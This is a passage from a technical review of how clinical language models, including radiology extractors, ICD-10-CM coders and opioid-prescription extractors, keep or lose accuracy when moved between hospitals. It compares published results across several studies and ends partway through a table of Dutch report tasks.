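The 2024 study suggests that the Royal Free's style does not make every extraction task harder. It used a smaller encoder to label whether each report showed a lung tumour, affected lymph nodes or spread elsewhere. The share of reports with all three labels right fell only from 86 percent at St Thomas' to 83 percent at the Royal Free. Those questions are usually the reason for the scan, whereas an incidental finding may get a single sentence in the middle of the report. The encoder also labelled whether the cancer findings were uncertain, and its F1 for that label fell from 0.87 to 0.77.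 The physicians also agreed least on that label, scoring only 0.38 on the same scale. Performance on labels that depend on judgement may therefore transfer less well between hospitals, although the two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different models and tasks.

A team could test the effect of layout more cleanly by rewriting reports, as Jeong and colleagues did. It could put the Royal Free findings into priority order without changing their content, then run the same model again. If the miss rate fell from 24 percent towards St Thomas' 11 percent, layout would be a major cause of the difference. *Can LLMs Turn French PET/CT Narrative Reports into Structured Knowledge ?* (2026) tested newer open-weight models on 620 PET-CT reports, but they all came from one hospital group in Geneva, so it did not test whether results transfer between institutions.

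### Prompt formats and decoding methods

Barlow's team fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of four prompt formats. Two formats required only the relevant sentences, and a report counted as positive if the model returned any. The other two required the sentences and then a label. This is a simple form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. In each pair, one format used JSON and the other used free text.

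| Prompt format | Document F1, St Thomas' | Document F1, Royal Free | Sentence F1, St Thomas' | Sentence F1, Royal Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and label, JSON | 0.917 | 0.790 | 0.754 | 0.522 |
| Sentences only, JSON | 0.885 | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.512 |
| Sentences and label, free text | 0.887 | 0.782 | 0.690 | 0.501 |
| Sentences only, free text | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.670 | 0.393 |

At document level, the formats ranked in the same order at both hospitals, though the differences at the Royal Free were small enough to be due to chance. At sentence level, the JSON formats scored highest at both, but the top two swapped places by narrow margins. A team that chose its prompt using St Thomas' data would also have made a good choice for the Royal Free. It could not have predicted its score there, however, because the best format at the Royal Free scored lower than the worst one at St Thomas'.

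The team also compared decoding methods, which turn a model's probabilities for the next token into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while nucleus sampling picks at random from the most likely tokens. Beam search follows several candidate answers at once and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. The team's hybrid method starts with greedy decoding and switches to nucleus sampling if the output is not valid JSON. After five failed attempts, it returns an empty answer, which counts as wrong.

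Beam search had the lowest F1 at both hospitals, and the other methods were nearly tied, but the trade-off between precision and recall differed between the hospitals. At St Thomas', replacing the hybrid method with a four-candidate beam search raised sentence precision by 2 points, from 0.787 to 0.805, and lowered recall by 12. At the Royal Free, it raised precision by 11 points, from 0.588 to 0.700, and lowered recall by 8. A hospital that mainly wanted to avoid wrong sentences would have had good reason to choose beam search based on the Royal Free results, but little reason based on the St Thomas' results.

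Invalid JSON appeared only at the Royal Free. Greedy decoding failed on one report there, and retrying didn't help because greedy decoding gives the same output every time. The hybrid method recovered by switching to sampling. It needed three or four retries per run with the sentences-only format and at most one with the format that also included a label.

St Thomas' had no failures in 250 reports, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, which is above the rate at the Royal Free. The failures at the Royal Free therefore do not prove that its reports were more likely to break the output. Because nothing failed at St Thomas', the test there could not show whether the fallback worked.

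## Diagnosis coding at two Taiwanese hospitals with nine models of different architectures

The London team moved a single fine-tuned model, so its results cannot show whether another model would have kept more of its accuracy. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on discharge summaries from one Taiwanese hospital, then ran all nine at a second without retraining.

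The models had to assign diagnosis codes from ICD-10-CM, a catalogue that hospitals use for billing and statistics. For example, I10 stands for high blood pressure and E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications. Taiwan's edition has about 71,900 diagnosis codes. Coding also requires some judgement, because under the rules an old illness in the patient's history gets a code only if it affected the current stay.

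### Same template, different use

The training summaries came from Kaohsiung Medical University Chung-Ho Memorial Hospital (KMUH), in southern Taiwan. The second hospital was Taitung MacKay Memorial Hospital (TMMH), in the east. Both hospitals write summaries to a national template with sections for discharge diagnosis, medical history, operation note, pathology report and treatment course, so transfer between them was easier than between hospitals with unrelated formats.

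Every summary at both hospitals had a discharge diagnosis, which human coders treat as the main basis for their codes. According to an earlier preprint of the study, *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), 99 percent of 125,820 KMUH summaries also had a medical history, 69 percent had an operation note and 52 percent had all five sections. At TMMH, the most common combination was discharge diagnosis, medical history and treatment course, and operation notes and pathology reports were much rarer. TMMH's summaries were also shorter. None reached the models' limit of 2,048 tokens, while 14 percent of KMUH's five-section summaries exceeded it.

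Clinicians at the two hospitals also put information in different places. At KMUH, most diagnoses that need a code are in the discharge diagnosis, but at TMMH the relevant facts are more scattered. In an invented example, a patient is admitted for chemotherapy, which has its own code, Z51.11. The discharge diagnosis at KMUH might read "breast cancer, admitted for chemotherapy", while at TMMH it might read only "breast cancer", with the chemotherapy mentioned under treatment course. A model that reads only the discharge diagnosis could assign Z51.11 at KMUH but would have no basis for it at TMMH.

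One of the nine models, PubMedGPT-2, could take only 1,024 tokens, so the team gave every model the discharge diagnosis alone.

### Scores at home, later and elsewhere

BiGRU and HAN are recurrent networks. BERT and PLM-ICD, a version of BERT strengthened for ICD coding, are encoders. The other five models are decoders, of which PubMedGPT-2 has 774 million parameters and the rest have seven billion each. MedLlama2 and BioMistral are medical adaptations of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which both date from 2023. BERT and GPT-2 are older, so all nine models are generations behind those a hospital would download now.

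The table gives F1 over all codes, pooled so that common codes count for more. The "held-out" summaries come from the same period as the training data, April 2019 to March 2021. The last column is the proportional fall in F1 from the held-out summaries to TMMH.

| Model | Type | KMUH, held-out | KMUH, late 2024 | TMMH, 2021–2022 | Loss at TMMH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | Recurrent | 0.571 | 0.501 | 0.184 | 68% |
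| HAN | Recurrent | 0.526 | 0.222 | 0.197 | 63% |
| BERT | Encoder | 0.466 | 0.421 | 0.115 | 75% |
| PLM-ICD | Encoder | 0.678 | unclear | 0.573 | 15% |
| PubMedGPT-2 | Decoder | 0.663 | 0.528 | 0.356 | 46% |
| Llama2 | Decoder | 0.749 | 0.723 | 0.605 | 19% |
| MedLlama2 | Decoder | 0.774 | 0.737 | 0.616 | 20% |
| Mistral | Decoder | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.618 | 19% |
| BioMistral | Decoder | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.620 | 21% |

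PLM-ICD's late-2024 score is unclear because the paper prints an F1 of 0.678, but its printed precision and recall give 0.704.

The models ranked in nearly the same order at both hospitals, though at TMMH HAN overtook BiGRU and Mistral passed MedLlama2 by 0.002. TMMH could therefore have used KMUH's results to choose a good model, much as the Royal Free could have used St Thomas' results to choose a good prompt format. But TMMH would have expected an F1 of 0.78 from that model, which scored only 0.62 there.

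Dai and colleagues also tried a way to choose among the decoders before fine-tuning them. They asked each one to define the 50 most common codes and had another language model pick the better definition from each pair. This ranked the five decoders in the same order as their later F1 scores at KMUH. The method is promising for drawing up a shortlist, but five models are too few to show that it works in general.

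### Whether decoders transfer better

The results support a narrower claim than Dai and colleagues' conclusion that decoders are more stable across hospitals. The four seven-billion-parameter decoders had the highest scores at TMMH, but PLM-ICD, an encoder, lost less than any of them, both proportionally and in points (0.105, compared with 0.142 to 0.160). PubMedGPT-2, a decoder, lost almost half its F1. Losses ranged from 15 to 75 percent among the encoders and from 19 to 46 percent among the decoders, so a model's type would have been a poor predictor of how much of its score it would lose between hospitals.

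Results were similar for the 50 most common codes. PLM-ICD fell from 0.842 to 0.711 and Llama2 from 0.868 to 0.731, both losses of 16 percent. BERT, a plain encoder, fell from 0.804 to 0.596, while PubMedGPT-2, a small decoder, fell from 0.860 to 0.459. BERT scored lower than PubMedGPT-2 at the home hospital but much higher at TMMH.

Model size may explain more of the results than architecture does. PubMedGPT-2 has about a ninth as many parameters as the other decoders, and it was the only decoder to collapse. But the study included no small decoder with better pretraining and no encoder near seven billion parameters, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the amount and kind of text each model learned from.

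A model can lose a smaller proportion of its score at a new hospital and still perform worse there than another model. TMMH would still do better with Llama2, which scored 0.605 there, than with PLM-ICD, which scored 0.573, although PLM-ICD's score at its home hospital was a better predictor of its score at TMMH.

### Missed codes and wrong codes

The large decoders' recall fell more than their precision at TMMH. BioMistral's recall fell from 0.765 at KMUH to 0.579 at TMMH, and its precision fell from 0.795 to 0.667. For every 1,000 codes it should have assigned, it missed 235 at KMUH and 421 at TMMH, while its wrong codes rose from about 197 to 289. It therefore assigned fewer codes overall at TMMH, and omissions accounted for about two-thirds of the extra errors.

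Some of the codes that the models missed were absent from their training data. The KMUH data contained 11,991 codes, a fraction of the catalogue, and coders at TMMH used some codes outside that set. One example is Z86.16, for a personal history of COVID-19, which became important after most of the training summaries had been written. A decoder writes its codes as text, so in principle it could produce one that was absent from its training examples, but the models failed to do so. The paper doesn't count these cases. They cannot fully explain the drop in performance, because the models also did worse at TMMH on the 50 codes most common in training.

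Another likely cause is that information is scattered across sections. The team could test this with a version of BioMistral that read all five sections, with "Nil" in place of any that were missing. Its training set also excluded near-duplicate summaries, which reduced it from 100,656 summaries to 85,820.

| BioMistral version | KMUH, late 2024 | TMMH |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge diagnosis only | 0.754 | 0.620 |
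| Same, without near-duplicates in training | 0.764 | 0.626 |
| All sections, without near-duplicates | 0.779 | 0.636 |

The extra sections raised F1 by 0.010 at TMMH and 0.015 at KMUH. If the scattered facts had caused most of the drop, the gain should have been much larger at TMMH. The model may have gained little there because it was trained on KMUH's summaries, where the answers are mostly in the discharge diagnosis, and so never learned to rely on the other sections. Training on some TMMH summaries would test this explanation. Dai and colleagues report that every TMMH summary fitted within the token limit, so their suggestion that the limit cut off useful text there cannot be right.

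The hospitals also differed in their mix of diagnoses and in who assigned the reference codes. Eleven coders worked on the late-2024 KMUH summaries and three on TMMH's, and coders can reasonably disagree about whether an old condition affected a hospital stay. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore reflect local coding habits that no model could infer from the summaries.

Payment depends heavily on the main diagnosis. In Dai and colleagues' preprint, the all-sections version of BioMistral got this diagnosis right in 73 percent of KMUH's late-2024 summaries and 57 percent of TMMH's.

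### A later year compared with another hospital

The late-2024 summaries let the team roughly separate the effects of time and place. The large decoders lost only 3 to 5 percent of their F1 at KMUH over the three and a half years after the training period, but 19 to 21 percent at TMMH, even though TMMH's summaries were much closer in time to the training data. For these models, the change of hospital reduced F1 four to six times as much as the change of date.

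The smaller models behaved less consistently. BERT lost 10 percent over time and 75 percent at TMMH. HAN lost 58 percent over time, almost as much as it lost at TMMH, and the paper gives no reason. A team using HAN could have found that its validation results no longer held even at the original hospital.

The late-2024 scores may be slightly too high. The summaries came from a trial in which KMUH's coders saw suggestions from HAN, PubMedGPT-2 or BioMistral during most of their weeks, and the codes they chose became the reference answers. Coders who accepted a doubtful suggestion would have raised that model's score. There is little sign of a large effect, though, because the scores of Llama2 and Mistral, whose suggestions the coders never saw, fell about as much as BioMistral's.

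The trial also ended early because Taiwan moved to a new version of ICD-10-CM. The late-2024 figures therefore measure how the models performed under gradual change with the old version. Switching to a new version could reduce their performance far more in a single day.

The same trial measured how long coders took, and PubMedGPT-2 saved them the most time despite being much less accurate than BioMistral. The trial was not run at TMMH, where the time savings might not carry over either, since coders would have had more missing codes to add by hand.

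### The lead of medically pretrained models

At KMUH, medical pretraining gave a small but consistent advantage. MedLlama2 beat Llama2 by 0.025 on the held-out summaries, and BioMistral beat Mistral by 0.020. At TMMH the leads shrank to 0.011 and 0.002. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, but a gap of 0.002 is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

BioMistral kept a clearer lead on the 50 most common codes at TMMH, scoring 0.746 to Mistral's 0.728. Medical pretraining may therefore still help with common diagnoses while doing little for rarer ones. PubMedGPT-2 did far worse at TMMH than the general-purpose Llama2, despite having been trained on 500,000 abstracts of medical papers.

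Results from Pakistan also suggest that training on medical text does not prepare a model for every hospital. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, fine-tuned four medical encoders on a public set of US notes to find problems, tests and treatments, then tested them on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital network. GatorTron, whose pretraining included a large body of clinical notes from Florida, lost 31 percent of its F1. ClinicalBERT, pretrained on notes from MIMIC-III, lost 21 percent. BioBERT, pretrained on medical papers, lost 20 percent, and BioMegatron, pretrained on medical papers and general web text, lost 18 percent. Four models are too few to show that pretraining on US notes makes transfer worse, and GatorTron scored lowest even on the US test. But pretraining on clinical notes did not visibly reduce the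 loss when the test notes came from another country.

### Llama and BERT on the same unfamiliar notes

The evidence for decoders is stronger in comparisons on simpler tasks. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024), Hu, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and BERT models on notes from three sources and tested them on those three and a fourth, i2b2. The models had to find concepts (problems, tests, drugs and other treatments) and then relations, which here included negations.

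| | UT Physicians | MTSamples | MIMIC-III | i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes used in training | 1,292 | 96 | 25 | 0 |
| Concepts, Llama 3 70B | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Concepts, Llama 3 8B | 0.929 | 0.869 | 0.843 | 0.852 |
| Concepts, BERT | 0.921 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| Relations, Llama 3 70B | 0.937 | 0.795 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| Relations, Llama 3 8B | 0.936 | 0.787 | 0.859 | 0.739 |
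| Relations, BERT | 0.898 | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.703 |

For concepts, the larger Llama's lead over BERT grew from 0.011 on the best-represented source to 0.074 on i2b2. About half of the i2b2 lead came from differences in where the models began and ended each phrase, since it shrank to 0.036 when overlapping phrases counted as matches. For relations, the Llama models were no more stable than BERT, as all three models' scores fell by 0.193 to 0.197 between UT Physicians and i2b2.

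The two types also made different errors on relations. On i2b2, BERT found more of the true relations than the larger Llama (77 percent compared with 73), but a smaller share of its answers were right (65 percent compared with 76). A registry with staff to delete wrong entries might reasonably prefer BERT.

Some of the i2b2 notes come from the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-III, so i2b2 was not an entirely unfamiliar source. The same team had labelled all four sources under one set of guidelines. These shared guidelines may explain why the models did so much better on unfamiliar notes than the model of Peng and colleagues, whose datasets each had their own label definitions. If so, much of the apparent failure to transfer between hospitals may come from differences in what was labelled.

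Llama's lead for concepts also depended on its training data. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 25 MIMIC-III notes alone, Llama scored 0.793 on i2b2 and BERT 0.783. The caption of that table names Llama 3 70B, but its rows name Llama 2 7B. Even if the rows are right, the full training set raised Llama's score on i2b2 by 0.053 and BERT's by only 0.015. The decoder seems to have benefited more from the larger and more varied set of examples, so comparing architectures after training on a few notes from one hospital may give different results from comparing them after training on many.

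### One set of cases written up by ten physicians

A Japanese study, *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, comes closer to isolating the effect of writing style. Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues fine-tuned a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 8B and a Japanese BERT to find disease names in published case reports. For the test, ten physicians each rewrote the same ten exam cases as progress notes in the style of their own hospitals. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse.

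| | Same type of document | Other type of document | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on case reports | 78.4 | 69.8 | 11% |
| BERT, trained on case reports | 73.7 | 59.8 | 19% |
| Llama, trained on progress notes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 18% |
| BERT, trained on progress notes | 79.7 | 55.5 | 30% |

Llama kept more of its F1 than BERT in both directions. Almost all of its advantage on the progress notes came from precision. For every 100 disease names in the notes, both models found about 70, but BERT also marked about 66 wrong phrases, compared with about 28 for Llama. BERT often mistook laboratory terms such as "platelets" and "tumor markers" for diseases. A filter that removed laboratory terms might therefore help BERT considerably but have less to remove from Llama's output.

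Because every physician wrote up every case, the researchers could compare the effect of the writer with the effect of the illness. Llama's scores varied little between physicians, while BERT did very badly on some physicians' notes. Both models' scores varied more between cases than between physicians. This fits the Taiwanese results, where the second hospital's different mix of diagnoses may have mattered as much as its writing style. However, the progress notes were imitations, and real notes written in a hurry may vary more in style.

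The study also tested GPT-4o, a proprietary model, without fine-tuning. With one worked example, its F1 was 53.4 on case reports and 49.9 on progress notes. This drop was smaller than either fine-tuned model's, but GPT-4o still scored 20 points below Llama on progress notes.

### Fine-tuning on the new site's notes

Hasheminasab's team also trained fresh copies of its four encoders on 120 notes from the Pakistani hospitals. This showed how much of each model's performance came from the fine-tuning data. The table gives F1 for problems, tests and treatments.

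| Model | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Trained and tested in Pakistan | Trained in Pakistan, tested on US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.838 | 0.580 | 0.782 | 0.423 |
| BioMegatron | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.833 | 0.578 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.814 | 0.622 |
| BioBERT | 0.867 | 0.697 | 0.832 | 0.593 |

Local training raised F1 on the Pakistani notes by 0.12 to 0.20, far more than the differences between most of the models. The training sets were similar in size (152 US notes and 120 Pakistani ones), so the gain came from training on notes that resembled the test notes. But different clinicians labelled the two sets, and a locally trained model would also have learned the local labellers' habits.

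The type of error depended on which country's notes a model was trained on. BioMegatron trained on US notes tended to mark too many values in the Pakistani notes, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.77. The copy trained in Pakistan tended to miss values in the US notes, with a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.53. The other three encoders mostly followed the same pattern, although ClinicalBERT and GatorTron missed only slightly more values than they wrongly marked in the US notes. A hospital using one of these models would need to know where the fine-tuning notes came from to decide whether to check for extra values or missing ones.

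## Opioid-treatment prescriptions at five clinics, read by eight open-weight models

The nine models in the Taiwanese study ranked in nearly the same order at a second hospital, but model rankings varied much more across prescription records from five rural US clinics. Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, ran eight open-weight models on these records without fine-tuning. Some of the best models at one clinic were among the worst at another.

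The records are prescriptions for opioid use disorder. Most are for tablets or films that patients take daily, such as buprenorphine, which dissolves under the tongue. Each record mixes short columns, such as the drug name and the number of refills, with a line of free-text instructions. The clinics' systems name and fill these columns differently. For each prescription, the model had to return the date, drug, duration, total quantity, daily quantity and number of refills. A script then calculated the days of medication:

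days = (refills + 1) × duration, if the record gives a duration

days = (refills + 1) × total quantity ÷ daily quantity, if it does not

One record from clinic C is for seven films with no refills, and the patient takes a quarter of a film once a day, so the supply lasts 7 ÷ 0.25 = 28 days. If a model returned one film a day, the calculated supply would be 7 days.

Researchers use such totals to judge whether a programme is getting treatment to more people. Hser, Mooney and colleagues (2023) used patient-days on medication as the main outcome of an earlier feasibility study in the same project, *Care coordination between rural primary care and telemedicine to expand medication treatment*. The total rose by 4.2 percent after six sites began referring patients to a telemedicine company. An extraction error that affected one period more than the other could easily hide or mimic a change of that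 size.

### Forced output and the two measures

Fei and colleagues used constrained generation, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a fixed JSON format. This prevents the broken JSON that occasionally appeared in the London study. The reasoning field comes first so that the model can work through the dose before giving the quantities. The format does not guarantee correct values, and because every field is optional, blank fields are also valid.

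Medical professionals annotated a subset of the records by hand. A model's output counted towards coverage only if it was readable and matched the annotated version on clinic, patient number, date and drug name. A model could lose coverage by miscopying a date, even if its JSON was valid. The team's checks also removed duplicates and blank or nonsensical values, which may have lowered coverage further. The paper does not break down the uncovered records by cause.

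Accuracy is the exact-match score on the covered records, and it also requires the right number of days of medication. Multiplying accuracy by coverage gives the share of all records that the model handled correctly. At clinic E, for example, Gemma 3 27B had the highest accuracy of any model, 99 percent, but covered only 46 percent of the records, so it got about 46 percent of all records right (0.46 × 0.99).

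The table gives this product for each model. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Clinic B | Clinic C | Clinic D | Clinic E | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated records | 5,295 | 4,402 | 139 | 426 | 10,269 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 90% | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| MedGemma-27B | 88% | 87% | 95% | 71% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 74% | 65% | 46% | 71% |
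| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 53% | 93% | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 36% | 26% | 41% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 16% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 1% | 95% | 65% | 50% |
| MedGemma-4B | 40% | 3% | 94% | 15% | 24% |

The last column includes clinic A, which had only seven annotated records, so each record changes the score by 14 percentage points, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 65 percent. The paper gives the total as 10,369 records, but its clinic counts add up to 10,269. Its overall coverage figures seem to use the larger number, which makes them about one percentage point too low.

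### Two models that trade places

Clinics C and E show the problem most clearly.

| | Coverage | Accuracy on covered records | Share of all records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic C, Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Clinic C, Qwen3-32B | 60% | 89% | 53% |
| Clinic E, Qwen2.5-32B | 52% | 90% | 47% |
| Clinic E, Qwen3-32B | 94% | 90% | 84% |

Qwen2.5-32B is 36 points ahead at clinic C and 37 points behind at clinic E. Almost all of the reversal comes from coverage. Accuracy is between 89 and 93 percent for both models at both clinics, so a team that looked only at accuracy might think either model was suitable for either clinic.

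The order of the clinics also changes between models. From best to worst, it is B, C, D, E for Qwen2.5-32B and D, E, B, C for Qwen3-32B, so it makes little sense to call clinic E's records difficult without naming the model. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of changing the site depends on the model.

When model and site interact, a model's score at a site is hard to predict even for someone who has tested that model elsewhere and other models at that site. Suppose a team had three of the four results above and had to estimate the fourth, Qwen3-32B's score at clinic E. Qwen2.5-32B scored 43 points lower at E than at C. Subtracting 43 points from Qwen3-32B's score at C gives an estimate of about 11 percent, but its actual score at E was 84 percent.

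The choice of model could also change which clinic appears to provide more medication. Suppose two clinics provide the same amount, one with records like clinic C's and the other with records like clinic E's, and researchers add up the days from the covered records. If the uncovered prescriptions are typical, the second clinic would appear to provide about 54 percent as much medication as the first with Qwen2.5-32B, while the first would appear to provide about 64 percent as much as the second with Qwen3-32B.

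Overall averages obscure most of this because clinics B and C supply 94 percent of the annotated records. If Qwen2.5-32B had failed on every record at clinic E, its overall score would have dropped only from 88 to 86 percent. Giving clinics B to E equal weight changes the order of the top models, with MedGemma-27B averaging 85 percent, Qwen3-32B 78 and Qwen2.5-32B 76.

MedGemma-27B's lowest score across these four clinics was 71 percent, which is also the highest minimum of the eight models, so it is a reasonable first candidate for a sixth clinic. But that choice is made with hindsight, and the model could do much worse at a new clinic. Qwen3-4B scored 88 and 95 percent at clinics B and D but got fewer than 1 record in 100 right at clinic C.

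### Size, medical training and stored precision

Neither model size nor medical training explains the pattern. Among the three Qwen3 models, the largest did best at clinic C and the smallest did best at clinic B. The effect of medical training varied with both model size and clinic. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with medical training that included health records. At 27 billion parameters, it beat plain Gemma at all four larger clinics, by 13 to 30 points. At 4 billion, it lost to plain Gemma at B, C and E but won by 32 points at D.

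The team also compressed the two models that swapped ranks to different degrees, storing Qwen2.5-32B with 8-bit parameters and Qwen3-32B with 4-bit parameters. It did not compress the other six models. The heavier compression might have contributed to Qwen3-32B's poor result at clinic C, but it is unlikely to explain that model's large lead at clinic E.

The size of the reversal is uncertain because clinic E's 426 records came from only 27 patients, or about 16 records each. Repeat prescriptions often use the same wording, so a few awkward phrases could account for many failures. Clinic C's records came from 286 patients, so the gap there is more reliable.

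The paper's text also differs from its table. The text gives Qwen3-32B a score of 0 percent at clinic A, but the table shows coverage of 43 percent and accuracy of 67 percent, which means three records matched and two were correct. The text puts Qwen3-8B's overall coverage at 48.0 percent, while the table puts it at 69.4 percent. The text may describe an earlier run. The table is more reliable because nearly all of its overall figures match those calculated from its clinic figures.

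### Six prompts for the clinics' record formats

Fei and colleagues conclude that their system harmonised the data "without site-specific engineering". Their appendix does not support this, because it contains six prompts, each with its own list of output fields, that specify which column to use for each value. For the drug name, one prompt specifies the column "epic_medication_name" and another specifies "DrugDescription". In their limitations section, Fei and colleagues hope that newer models will need less prompt customisation.

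The system saved some work because nobody had to write code to interpret instructions such as "every 8 hours as needed for up to 28 days". But a new clinic with a different record format would need a new prompt, written by someone who knows what the columns contain.

Such a prompt can itself cause errors. The prompt that fits clinic B's column names tells the model to take the total quantity from the dosing instructions. Clinic B's sample record lists the quantity, "84 tablet", in a separate column, while the instructions give only one tablet every 8 hours for up to 28 days. A model that followed the prompt would have to calculate 3 × 28 instead of copying the number. If the team used the prompt as published, it may have caused some of the errors at clinic B.

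Clinics C and E have nearly identical column names, and only one of the six prompts fits them, so different prompts probably do not explain the reversal between the two Qwen models. The cause may be what staff type into the columns. In clinic C's sample record, the summary column repeats the drug name, whereas in clinic E's it notes that the patient missed an appointment. Two sample records are too few to confirm this explanation, but they show that staff at different clinics can use the same column differently.

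Clinic C's sample instructions also end with "XS2110928", probably a registration number that prescribers once needed for buprenorphine. Under the prompts' shared rules, the model should read "X10" as 10 days unless the number is unusually large. This exception may be meant to keep registration numbers from being read as durations. According to the DEA's *Informational Documents*, prescriptions no longer need these numbers, so they should become rarer in newer records. The rule could still cause errors at a clinic where "X60" means 60 tablets. For a patient who takes two a day, it would turn a 30-day supply into 60 days.

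### Missing doses

The researchers reviewed the outputs with experts and found three recurring errors. The first occurred because about 20 percent of clinic B's records lacked a key entry, such as the dosing instructions or total quantity. They replaced missing daily quantities with the typical value for the same drug, and missing totals with the median.

Replacing a missing value with a typical one works well only if most patients receive similar prescriptions. Clinic B's sample patient has 84 tablets and takes up to three a day, which makes 28 days. If the daily quantity were missing and the typical value were two, the result would be 42 days. Using the median total can cause a similar error. In *Retention on Buprenorphine for Opioid Use Disorder in Justice-Involved Individuals*, a study from Texas, patients received a first prescription for 7 days and later ones for 30. If the total were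 missing from a first prescription there, using the median would probably record one week of treatment as a month.

The damage also depends on how many records have gaps. *Subgroup identification of disparities in buprenorphine discontinuation in opioid-use disorder* (Zhang, Jaimes-Buitron and colleagues, 2026) used the median to fill in missing or invalid supply lengths in national insurance claims. Only 0.56 percent of its records needed this, so a poor guess would hardly affect the results. At clinic B, a poor guess could affect up to one record in five.

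The gaps also make clinic B's scores harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-32B got 90 percent of the records right, so at least half of the records with gaps must have counted as correct. The paper does not explain how the annotators handled missing entries. If the annotators filled the gaps by the same rule, part of the score measures agreement with that rule rather than with the prescriber's intent.

### Weekly and monthly injections

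The second error involved long-acting injections, which made up about 5 percent of prescriptions at clinics C and E. The models often failed to convert a weekly or monthly schedule into daily and total quantities. Clinic D's sample record, for example, is for one injection of Vivitrol every four weeks with two refills, which covers 3 × 28 = 84 days. If a model returned a total quantity of one and a daily quantity of one, the calculated duration would be 3 days.

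The team corrected these cases by setting the duration manually from the documented schedule. That should work at any clinic that records the schedule clearly, though someone still has to decide how many days to count as a month. The shared rules in the prompts describe Vivitrol as monthly and count a month as 30 days, which would give 90 days for clinic D's prescription instead of 84. Under exact matching, that difference could cause the whole record to be marked wrong. *Impact of opioid agonist therapies on non-fatal and fatal overdose*, a study from Ontario, also counted each long-acting buprenorphine injection as 30 days.

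A rule based only on the drug's name would be riskier, because the FDA has approved Brixadi, a buprenorphine injection, in both weekly and monthly versions. Counting every Brixadi injection as 30 days would record more than four times the actual coverage for the weekly version. The strengths do not overlap (8 to 32 milligrams for the weekly version and 64 to 128 for the monthly one), so a clinic that uses Brixadi could add a rule that uses strength to tell them apart.

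A team might miss this error if it validated its system at a clinic that rarely gives injections. Long-acting injections made up 0.35 percent of buprenorphine prescriptions in the national claims that Zhang and colleagues studied. Hser and colleagues report that two clinics with many prescribers offered injections during the pandemic to reduce face-to-face visits. A change in local treatment can therefore make an extraction error more common even if the record system stays the same.

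### Units and limits on plausible values

The third error came from units. The daily quantity is normally a number of tablets or films, but some entries gave a mass, such as "250 g", and the models returned 250 as the daily count. Fei and colleagues added a step to standardise units and a cap on extreme values. They also checked that the total quantity was not smaller than the daily quantity, which would flag a prescription for 28 films with a daily quantity of 250.

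The same check would flag clinic A's sample record even if the model copied it perfectly. The prescribed quantity is 1, but the instructions are for two tablets a day and then, in brackets, two in the morning and one in the evening. The 1 may be a default entry or refer to a pack. At a clinic that routinely counts packs in that column, the check would flag many correct outputs.

A cap on daily quantity has to account for the strength of each tablet or film. A patient on 24 milligrams of buprenorphine a day could take three 8-milligram films or twelve 2-milligram ones. A cap of four films a day might suit a clinic that prescribes only the stronger film, but it would reject a valid prescription for twelve of the weaker ones. A cap in milligrams avoids that problem, but it still has to be high enough. The FDA has recommended label changes to make clear that neither 16 nor 24 milligrams a day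 is a maximum.

A suitable limit on duration depends on what one record represents. Zhang and colleagues capped supply lengths at 90 days, which affected only 88 of nearly 4.5 million claims. The formula for the five clinics also counts future refills, so a 30-day prescription with three refills comes to 120 days. Capping that total at 90 days would remove a quarter of the prescribed treatment.

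## Fifteen open-weight models on six medical report tasks

The ranking of the two Qwen models reversed at the opioid clinics, which is a reason not to rely on another site's ranking. A much broader comparison was more encouraging. Spaanderman and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on six tasks from hospitals in the Netherlands, England and the Czech Republic. Without fine-tuning, the best of them scored close to the level of agreement between human annotators.

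### The tasks and the best scores

Twelve of the models were general-purpose: three large (235 to 685 billion parameters), three medium (49 to 109 billion), three small (8 to 27 billion) and three tiny (1.5 to 4 billion). The other three were trained on medical data. The researchers ran every model with six prompting strategies. Three strategies differed only in the number of examples they gave the model: none, one or three ("few-shot"). Chain-of-thought prompts added worked reasoning to the examples, and self-consistency combined the answers from several chains of thought. A prompt graph split the task into linked questions, so a later question could depend on an earlier answer.

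For fields with fixed options, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of recall across the options. Numbers had to match exactly. For free text, they used another model to score how close two phrases were in meaning. The task score is the average over all fields.

| Task | Hospital and language | Reports | Fields | Top-ranked model and prompt | Score | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
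| Bowel cancer spread to the liver | Rotterdam, Dutch | 864 | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick, chain-of-thought | 0.89 | – |
| Liver tumours | Rotterdam, Dutch | 289 | 13 | Gemma 3 27B, few-shot | 0.95 | – |
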